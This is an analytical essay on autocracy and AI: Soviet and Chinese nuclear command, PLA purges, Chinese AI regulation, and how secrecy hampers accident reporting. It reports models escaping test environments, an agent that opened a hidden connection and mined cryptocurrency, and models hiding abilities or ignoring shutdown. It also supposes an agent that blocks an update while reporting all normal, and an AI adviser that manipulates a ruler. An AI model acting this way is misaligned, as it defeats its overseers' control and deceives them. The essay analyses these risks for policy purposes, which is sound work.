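An autocrat who fears that a surprise attack will kill him has a reason to give a machine some authority over nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how the Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Russia may still use in some form. Once leaders activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

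A coup alone could not have triggered the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, because cutting off the leaders' communications was not enough without a nuclear explosion. Even then, a person made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, even though the regime was very afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike and had many reasons to distrust officers.

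An officer also prevented a possible disaster in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an officer in the same position today might trust the machine, since people tend to defer to automated advice. They also warn that hackers could cause or prevent a launch, and that there is almost no data on nuclear war with which to train an AI system.

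Automation might still attract a ruler as a way to win a confrontation. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer could be programmed to carry it out anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. In all three experiments, they found some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than ordinary ones, though the results were inconsistent.

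An automated threat works by taking the decision out of the ruler's hands, which is a serious drawback for an autocrat whose position depends on being the only person who can give such an order. In remarks reported by the nuclear security organisation NTI, Horowitz predicted that leaders who are less sure their weapons would survive a first strike are more likely to automate. China's larger arsenal should therefore make automation less attractive, though its shorter response times make it more attractive.

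### The Party and the gun

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and that the gun must never command the Party. PLA units still have a political commissar, who is equal in rank to the commander and can block an order, and a Party committee that makes major decisions collectively. Under the "chairman responsibility system", Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the final word on all important military matters.

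Xi has also reorganised the forces in ways consistent with coup-proofing. In 2016 he broke up four powerful general departments and replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands. Since 2018 the People's Armed Police, which handles riots, has answered only to the Central Military Commission, so ministries and provincial leaders no longer share command of it.

The purges of 2026 reached the top of the army. Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the commission, was the son of a close friend of Xi's father, and outsiders had long regarded him as Xi's closest military ally. In January the authorities revealed that they were investigating him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. In August they removed both men from the state's version of the commission, leaving two active members out of seven, including Xi (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*,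 2026). In September the Politburo expelled them from the Party and the army for alleged disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, 2026). An October meeting of the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures (Lianhe Zaobao, *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems*, 2026).

The general who led the purges, Zhang Shengmin, is a former political commissar whom Xi has since promoted to the Politburo (Wright, 2026, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*). Zhang Youxia, by contrast, was the most senior officer with combat experience, having fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam. Analysts quoted in *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026) think the purges have strengthened Xi's control and may have made the army less ready for a complex operation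 such as an invasion of Taiwan.

The crackdown looks like a choice of loyalty over competence, but it also targeted real corruption. It began with cases of fraud in buying equipment, including for the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, argues in The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the army fight better. The official charge against Zhang and Liu was more political, with the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, accusing them of undermining the Party's absolute leadership over the military.

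A leader who cannot trust his closest general has reason to favor autonomous weapons that obey him, but he has also just removed many of the experienced officers who would have to supervise them.

### AI in command

Chinese military writers have discussed AI in command for about a decade. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, forcing people to leave more decisions to machines. Distrust of officers' abilities also makes AI appealing. Since about 2015, the PLA's press has repeated a complaint that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

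Researchers have begun to build such tools. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job the team said would take human planners 48 hours. A private company's model was thus being used for military planning, at least in research, and the army would need to know that nobody had tampered with it.

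The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that scientists at a PLA college in Shijiazhuang had created a virtual commander for computer war games, because senior commanders had no time to take part in so many. It could make decisions without human help, but the scientists kept it in the laboratory. The newspaper explained that AI could not be allowed to lead troops because the Communist Party must command the armed forces.

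Other authors stress technical limits. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many doubts about the PLA's data, sensors and networks, and about whether commanders could trust AI systems. A PLA Daily commentary from around the beginning of 2025 proposed that people make the plans and AI carry them out.

These writers agree that a human commander should stay in charge, but for different reasons. Engineers worry that the software will make mistakes. Political writers worry that a machine doesn't fit into the Party's chain of command, because a commissar can't question its loyalty as he would a colonel's. Neither group seems to have written much in public about the main danger that the guardianship dilemma predicts, which is that disloyal commanders could use a system that obeys them. They may discuss it in private,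 since an officer could hardly publish an article on how to seize control of the army.

### What Beijing has agreed to

China's position on banning autonomous weapons sounds stricter than it is. At United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their position paper listed five characteristics of such weapons:

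- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they can learn and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

A drone with a working off-switch would fall outside this definition, even if it chose every target itself. Few armies would want a weapon that had all five characteristics. The definition is, however, consistent with a regime's fear of weapons that nobody can recall. The Geneva talks take place under a treaty on armed conflict that does not cover riots, so even a strict ban there would not restrict police robots.

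China abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to study the challenges of autonomous weapons. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a later Chinese statement that calls "military intelligentization" a major trend in the world's armed forces and asks for governance based on consultation.

The United States and China have agreed on more about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement that Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted making a public declaration until then. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic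 Stability* treats the agreement as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. It suggests going further with an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which armies would share information about how they deploy weapons that use machine learning.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes two versions of this promise. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Only the broader version would cover a drone that picks out a single soldier. The narrower one could allow thousands of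 autonomous drones to take part in an attack once a general had ordered it.

Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It comes with a few practical steps. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Nuclear diplomacy has produced little more. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps, and the most recent Chinese-American meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

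An autocrat gives up almost nothing by making these promises, because both require a human to take part and he intends to fill that role himself.

### Riot control, drones and nuclear command

The theoretical argument is strong for riot control, but there is little evidence to support it. In 2016 a Chinese military university presented AnBot, a patrol robot with an electric riot-control device operated remotely by a person. In 2024 police in Wenzhou tried out a ball-shaped patrol robot that can reportedly fire nets and tear gas. Both are closer to the remote-controlled robots in the comment on Roff's essay than to autonomous weapons. China still uses hundreds of thousands of human riot police, and no government is publicly known to have let a machine decide whom to shoot in a crowd of its own citizens. The change to the armed police in 2018 shows that Xi wants central command over whoever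 suppresses unrest, so he would probably want it over robots as well. China has not accepted any limit on police robots that would count against the prediction.

Battlefield drones are poor evidence that regime security drives weapons policy, because nearly every military wants them. Horowitz notes in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries, many of them democratic, have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The war in Ukraine has given every army a reason to build drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts their link to the pilot. These drones raise a version of the always/never problem, because nobody can recall a jammed drone that continues, but if it stops, the enemy can block attacks by jamming. Coup-proofing predicts that the PLA will accept more failed attacks than its rivals to keep the link. No published evidence shows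 whether it does. Foreign competition is enough to explain the demand for drones, and regime security might explain only who controls them.

Nuclear command offers the best evidence, but it supports only half of the prediction. Autocrats have kept nuclear weapons under central command, often by keeping warheads away from the officers who would fire them, but they have not tried to replace those officers with machines. The Soviet Union left the final step of its most automated system to a person, and China has publicly accepted human control. The United States, Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, while Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Fear of a mistaken launch, which every nuclear power shares, is therefore as good an explanation as fear of a coup.

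The evidence supports Prediction 5's claim about central command better than its claim that regimes want to do without soldiers. The Party has tightened its control over human forces and insists that AI stay under human commanders, but it has not yet shown that it trusts software more than the officers it keeps purging. That could change if robots became good enough to replace riot police, because riot control is where a refusal to shoot would hurt the regime most and a machine's mistake would hurt it least.

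## Whether political controls also keep AI under human control

The Chinese Communist Party wants people in command of its weapons and has long experience making companies obey. That experience may not help against a model that stops obeying its own developers. Chinese regulators built their controls on AI companies mainly to deal with speech, data and powerful businessmen, but the same controls could still work on a runaway system if they measured or stopped the right things.

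### Five tools

A register of models would help keep AI under human control if it showed the authorities which powerful models exist, where copies of them run, what those copies may do without approval, and who can shut them down. In China, companies register a model when they offer it to the public, and the Interim Measures exempt systems that stay inside a lab. Those internal systems matter a great deal for human control because a lab's own agents run its newest models and often have access to its code and computers. The 2026 export rules give officials earlier notice of some models but do not require companies to report who could shut them down.

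Testing before release would have to examine what a model does when it has tools and a task. Evaluators might tell an agent to stop halfway through a job and count how often it continues. They might also test whether it copies itself to another machine when given the chance, or whether it scores lower on a test when a high score would lead to restrictions. They would need to run these tests before the lab used the model internally. China's chatbot standard covers what a model says, so a company can pass without ever testing whether its model shuts down when told to.

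Chinese researchers already know how to run the missing tests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, unsupervised AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The 2026 update added agents that change for the worse as they extend their own memory and tools. The voluntary framework behind these tests has yellow lines, which call for extra protection, and red lines, which can lead a developer to halt development or release. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside labs that Anthropic has advocated.

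The CAC's power to withdraw a service works well against a chatbot, because the company runs every copy and will obey the order. To stop a runaway system, the order would also have to reach the internal copies that customers never see, and the model would have to stop when the company told it to. The order cannot reach an open-weight model at all. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, admitted it could not control how people modified its GLM-5.3 model once it published the weights.

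The Chinese state may be able to control an AI system better by cutting off its computing hardware than by suspending a service. The most capable models need large computers, and the state owns the telecoms operators and can give orders to cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that computing providers watch their machines for signs of an AI system copying itself, and cut off its hardware in an emergency. A government that can make every provider in the country comply within hours has an advantage here, although that power would not stop a copy running abroad.

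In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The types include AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors, and the guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. To stop a runaway agent quickly, a lab would also need staff who can recognise that the agent is acting on its own, and a rule on who may switch it off without asking permission.

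There may be little time to stop a model from being copied. Copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of parameters takes a little over six hours on a connection of one gigabit per second, and under forty minutes on one ten times faster. A monitor that reads conversations for forbidden subjects could not detect this, though an alarm for unusually large outgoing transfers could.

The last tool is personal responsibility. Managers must sign a chatbot application, so regulators know whom to blame. China has used the same idea in coal mining, where managers have been required to go underground with their miners since 2010. Deaths in coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 300 in 2020. The closure of thousands of small, dangerous mines probably contributed more to this decline, but personal responsibility is at least a familiar way of making Chinese companies safer.

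A manager may never learn that a model hid an ability during testing, whereas a roof collapse is hard to miss. To reduce the risk of losing human control, a lab would need a named person who understands such tests and has the authority to stop a training run. The people who sign a chatbot application mainly vouch for the model's data and answers.

### The case for political control

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, which helps to write Chinese standards and advises Chinese labs, so he knows the system from the inside but also has an interest in showing that it works. In a 2025 essay for *Time*, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", he pointed to the national emergency plan, the assessments that companies must pass before launch, and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The removals targeted products such as unregistered services and tools that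 fake nude pictures. They show that regulators can take products off the market quickly, but they are little evidence of whether regulators could control runaway AI.

China already requires companies to test their chatbots, so it could add a test of whether an agent accepts a shutdown command. TC260 could include the test and a pass mark in the next version of the chatbot standard, and the CAC could then ask every applicant for the result. This would not need a legislative vote, and no company would dare to challenge it in court. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tse for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, said that China's testing requirements for consumer products were stronger than any American requirement, though roughly equal to what the leading American labs did voluntarily.

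*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* makes a similar point about the chatbot standard, whose exact pass marks show that regulators are willing to set numerical limits on what a model may do. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new Chinese roadmap for AI standards.

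The leadership has a self-interested reason to use this power. Xi purged even his closest military ally in 2026, so he is unlikely to knowingly share power with an AI system. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that Xi's interest in keeping order gives other governments a chance to cooperate with him on AI risks, but that this chance is shrinking.

Some Chinese experts treat easing the Party's fears and protecting humanity as a single goal. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the CAC's website that the Governance Framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, as China Daily reported. An official who accepts this view can work on preventing runaway AI without seeming to neglect the Party.

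Warnings from the top also get things moving. Tse told Labenz that technology companies and policymakers are closely intertwined in Chinese cities, more so than in Silicon Valley and Washington. Several companies did more about safety in the months after Xi's speech in July 2026:

- ByteDance set up a new safety department, Concordia AI reported in October.
- DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation of one of its models, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.
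- Zhipu staff worked with Concordia on a set of safety practices for open models, published by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

The companies had other reasons to act. American and Chinese models had escaped from test environments that summer, and foreign customers wanted reassurance. The timing fits Tse's argument, but the companies might have acted then even if Xi had never given the speech.

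### Obedient but unsafe

A model can say everything the Party wants and still act against its operators' wishes. For example, a power company might use an AI agent to keep its billing software running. If the agent found that a security update would force a restart, it could block the update and report that everything was normal. Its answers would still pass the political test, because it would not have mentioned Taiwan or insulted a leader.

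One of Moonshot's Kimi models deflected requests for help with petitions in Chinese cities, as a censor would want. In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment. Unlike American models in similar incidents, it did not go on to attack outside companies (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)). Political training is unlikely to have caused the escape, since American models escaped too, but it did not prevent it.

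Political training may even make a model harder to oversee. A model that gives a factual answer in English and an evasive one in Chinese has learned to vary its honesty by audience, which is a problem when engineers need to question it about its own actions. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces Concordia AI's monitoring of 15 developers around the world, treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control. On an honesty test scored out of 100, only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. The low scores were too common for Chinese censorship alone to explain, so the evidence that political training makes models less honest in general is weak.

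Critics also argue that political tests use up effort that should go to more dangerous problems. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had published safety results specific to that model, only nine of them by launch day. Companies may have tested more in private. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly checked its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

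The critics are right about priorities, but political tests probably do not take many people away from tests for loss of human control. A content reviewer can judge an answer about Tiananmen Square, while a test for self-replication needs a machine-learning engineer and a secure computer system. Companies that face no political exam neglect the same dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- on existential safety and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

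### The adviser a dictator trusts

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats' self-interest could weaken their control of AI, because suspicion of their own subordinates could lead them to trust an AI system over people. He imagines a dictator whose security algorithm warns him one night that his defence minister will have him killed in the morning, and asks for permission to strike first. If the dictator refuses and the warning is true, he dies, but if he gets used to saying yes, the algorithm can remove anyone, including people who suggest switching it off.

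Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. Sejanus became the most powerful man in the city by controlling what information reached Tiberius. An AI system seeking power in a democracy would have to win over or deceive many people and institutions, whereas in a dictatorship it might only need to manipulate one fearful ruler.

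The system could cause this without seeking power. Suppose one general in a hundred is plotting, and an honest but imperfect AI adviser spots nine plotters in ten and wrongly accuses one loyal general in twenty. About 85 percent of its warnings will then be false. The ruler has no good way to discover this, because an imprisoned general cannot show that he would have stayed loyal. Each arrest also removes someone who might have contradicted the adviser. After the purges of 2026, few people remain at the top of China's army to challenge such a system.

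The political controls would not catch such an adviser, which could consistently praise the Party and get full marks on the chatbot test. A ruler might buy several advisers and compare them, as Saddam Hussein kept several intelligence agencies to watch one another. This would help only if the advisers were independent. Advisers built from the same open model might make the same mistake, and capable ones might collude, so Shanghai AI Lab's test for collusion is relevant.

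Harari's scenario is a forecast, and no ruler is publicly known to rely on AI in this way. A suspicious ruler may also distrust the engineers who built the AI adviser. For now the Party's doctrine keeps people in command, and its security minister counts decisions made by algorithms among the risks of AI. Still, the scenario weakens the claim that a ruler will never share power with a machine. He may not notice he is doing so, because to him it would look like getting better information about his enemies.

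### Tests of Chinese models

Published tests give a mixed picture of what Chinese models can do and how well their safeguards work. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab reported that no recent frontier model it tested had crossed a red line. Some reasoning models had crossed the lower, yellow line for self-replication and for deception, but no model had crossed it for hacking or unsupervised AI research. AI has improved a great deal since then. In autumn 2025 Concordia AI found that its highest index of loss-of-control risk had risen by 50 percent in a year, compared with 31 percent for hacking and 38 percent for biological risk. In August 2026 it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

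Government-linked evaluators have concentrated on hacking. In November 2025 the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people with no expertise could get complete attack code. The report is a good precedent for state testing of dangerous abilities, though it covered misuse by people rather than models acting on their own.

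In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) reports that the model got, on average, to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, but a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never took over the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

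Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. This shows that a leading Chinese model reached the public in 2026 without working safeguards against hacking, under a licensing system that had for three years required models to refuse forbidden political questions. The test does not compare the two countries' protections, because the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

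Chinese AI may have appeared safe so far partly because it is less advanced than American AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans. Thorbecke replies that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by its founder Liang Wenfeng, calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy".

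### Moonshot and Zhipu hold back

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises in which the model practises tasks, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

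| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 percent |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at hacking. Moonshot kept to its stated aim, since a rival open model already scored higher. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on hacking material again.

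A week before the release, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI that writes malicious code. Moonshot must have filtered the data earlier, so the proposal cannot have been the immediate cause, though the company may have known it was coming. Moonshot also needed to repair its reputation after the British and American test and the escape in August. Either fear of the regulator or concern for customers would have led it to filter the data.

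Zhipu had already delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which gives maintainers a chance to fix them before attackers have the model. Such a delay makes the state's existing tools more useful, because while the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can still correct it and the CAC can still order its withdrawal.

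In these cases, political control and technical safety are most closely aligned on hacking, which threatens the state's own networks as well as everyone else's. Restraint on hacking also slightly reduces the danger from a runaway agent, which would probably have to break into other computers to spread. The rules on models that ignore a shutdown command or hide their abilities have not changed in a similar way.

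## Secrecy, accident reporting and foreign inspection

Officials cannot deal with a model that ignores a shutdown command if the lab doesn't tell them about it. Prediction 6 is that an autocracy will demand confidential reports to the central authorities, publish little, punish people who publicise failures and keep foreign inspectors out. These aims conflict, because subordinates who see colleagues punished for publicising failures may also hide failures from the ruler.

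### Why bad news stops on the way up

The economist Amartya Sen describes an extreme case of false reporting in *Development as Freedom* (1999). During the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward of 1958, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the country's leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

An official can gain by hiding an accident from his superiors. Suppose he would lose his job for reporting it but go to prison if caught hiding it, and he considers prison four times as bad. He does better by hiding it if the chance of discovery is below one in four. Longer prison terms for concealment would make him more likely to report it, but harsher punishment for the accident itself would make him less likely to. Reports also pass through several offices. If officials at each of four levels pass on 80 percent of the bad news they receive,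 about 41 percent of it reaches the ruler.

To encourage honest reporting, American aviation regulators usually don't punish pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system within ten days. China set up a similar system in 2004.

A ruler can also learn about failures from the press. In "Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media" (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argue that journalists help a dictator find out which officials are incompetent, but also help citizens find out how many others are dissatisfied. They found that media were less free in oil-rich dictatorships, where rulers have less need of competent officials. Peter Lorentzen's "China's Strategic Censorship" (2014) models a regime that lets journalists expose local corruption and tightens censorship when discontent rises. These papers suggest that an autocracy would disclose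 some accidents, mainly those that embarrass companies and junior officials.

### Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19

| Disaster | Early alarm inside the system | What officials then told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Explosion, 26 April 1986 | An accident had happened, 28 April | Almost 3 days |
| SARS | Experts' report in Guangdong province, 27 January 2003 | Guangdong had an outbreak, 11 February | 15 days |
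| COVID-19 | A Wuhan doctor reported unusual pneumonia, 27 December 2019 | The virus spread between people, 20 January 2020 | 24 days |

At Chernobyl, the plant's director told his superiors that the reactor was intact. He passed on a radiation reading of 3.6 roentgens an hour, the most the available instruments could measure. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion. The Soviet government said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

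Secrecy also helped cause the accident. Tests at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this, but the operators at Chernobyl had no clear warning of it when they pressed the emergency button.

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, first appeared in Guangdong in November 2002. Officials marked an expert report on the disease, dated 27 January 2003, "top secret". According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, nobody with the clearance to open it was available at the provincial health bureau for three days. On 3 April the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 in a single military hospital and told the press. On 20 April the official figure for the city rose from 37 to 339, and the Party removed the health minister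 and Beijing's mayor.

China then built an online system that let hospitals report infections directly to the national disease control centre. Officials said it cut reporting time from five days to four hours. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, China told the World Health Organization (WHO) within days of identifying it and shared the virus's genetic sequence.

The system failed in Wuhan because hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of it, *The New York Times* reported in March 2020. The police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The central government also concealed what it knew. On 14 January 2020, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents that the Associated Press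 obtained. The public learned only six days later that the virus spread between people. Shengjie Lai, Nick Ruktanonchai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2020) that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had begun its control measures a week earlier.

### Drexel and Kelley's warning

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this history to AI in "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). During the Cold War, the superpowers worried about nuclear weapons, but the worst nuclear disaster happened at a power station. Drexel and Kelley argue that governments now make a similar mistake by worrying more about AI weapons than about AI accidents. They think a serious accident is especially likely in China, because Beijing tolerates technological hazards and has often mishandled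 the crises that followed.

China's response to H7N9 bird flu and the fall in its coal-mining deaths are good evidence that it can learn to report and prevent accidents. Democracies also hide failures. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the official inquiry's full report, which the British public did not see until 1988. Boeing kept important facts about the 737 MAX's flight-control software from American regulators before two crashes killed 346 people.

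These examples weaken the claim that concealment is unique to autocracies, but the governments managed to hide different things. The British authorities banned the sale of local milk within days of the fire, so people knew that something had gone wrong but not why. In Wuhan, the authorities hid the danger itself while people could still have protected themselves.

Wuhan also shows that officials in an autocracy can bypass a good reporting system when the news is politically awkward. A routine bird flu report embarrassed nobody important. Officials might likewise report a routine AI accident, such as a faulty customer-service agent, but bypass the system if the accident involved a model that the province's leaders had promoted as a national champion.

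Foreigners would probably notice an AI agent attacking their networks, as the Swedes noticed the radiation from Chernobyl, but they would have no way of knowing that an unreleased model had deceived its testers. Officials and managers gain most from staying silent about accidents like the second, which are unlikely to be discovered. The small number of known AI accidents in China is therefore weak evidence of how many have happened.

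### Reports to the centre

Several Chinese rules require confidential reports. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other companies have had to report them to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China within four. A leak of more than a million people's personal data counts as serious. If the incident is major, the provincial office has another hour to tell the national one. A company that had taken reasonable precautions and reports promptly may receive a lighter penalty or none.

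These rules cover an AI agent that wipes a hospital's records, because this makes the hospital's systems fail. They do not clearly cover a model that hides an ability during a test, since nothing has broken. A lab also would not have to report an agent that tried and failed to leave its sandbox, although such near misses are the best warning of a later accident. TC260's guidelines on generative AI incidents come closer to covering these cases, since they include categories for tampered models and backdoors, but they are voluntary.

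China's rules on software flaws also put reporting to the state first. Since September 2021, companies that learn of a flaw in their own products have had to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a fix exists, or send unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how the industry ministry shares the reports with a body under the Ministry of State Security, which could use them for hacking.

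In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told its American maintainers. This was normal practice for protecting users, but China's industry ministry, which learned of the flaw from others two weeks later, suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. A Chinese lab that found a dangerous behaviour shared by several countries' models would therefore have reason to hesitate before warning foreign developers.

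### Failures that become public

Chinese developers have published some embarrassing failures. At the end of 2025, a team linked to Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* that its agent, ROME, had acted without instruction during training. The agent opened a hidden connection from its computer to an outside machine and used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team learned of this from security alerts at Alibaba Cloud, not from its own monitoring of the training. The agent's behaviour is close to what TC260 later described as taking outside resources without authorisation, and the team could easily have left it out of the paper.

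DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that its R1 model was much easier to trick into giving harmful answers when the filter around it was off. The company had been less forthcoming that January, when the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database quickly, but the public learned about it from Wiz.

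Other accidents become public because people die or complain. In March 2025, three students died in Anhui province when a Xiaomi car hit a concrete barrier shortly after its driver-assistance system warned of an obstacle. Three days later, Xiaomi published the car's speed and the sequence of warnings. The industry ministry soon told carmakers to stop exaggerating the abilities of such systems in advertisements.

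In 2022, bank depositors in Zhengzhou posted evidence online that their health codes had turned red. The city then admitted that officials had wrongly assigned red codes to 1,317 people, and it punished five of the officials.

These disclosures fit Lorentzen's model, since they embarrassed companies and city officials. China is less open about matters that might involve the central state. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, and in 2025 the aviation regulator reportedly refused to release information on the investigation, saying it might endanger national security and social stability. China publishes no regular account of errors by police cameras or predictive policing software. The American government is also secretive about its security systems, but people wrongly arrested there because of facial recognition have sued the police and made the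 errors public.

### Which arguments about AI risk censors allow

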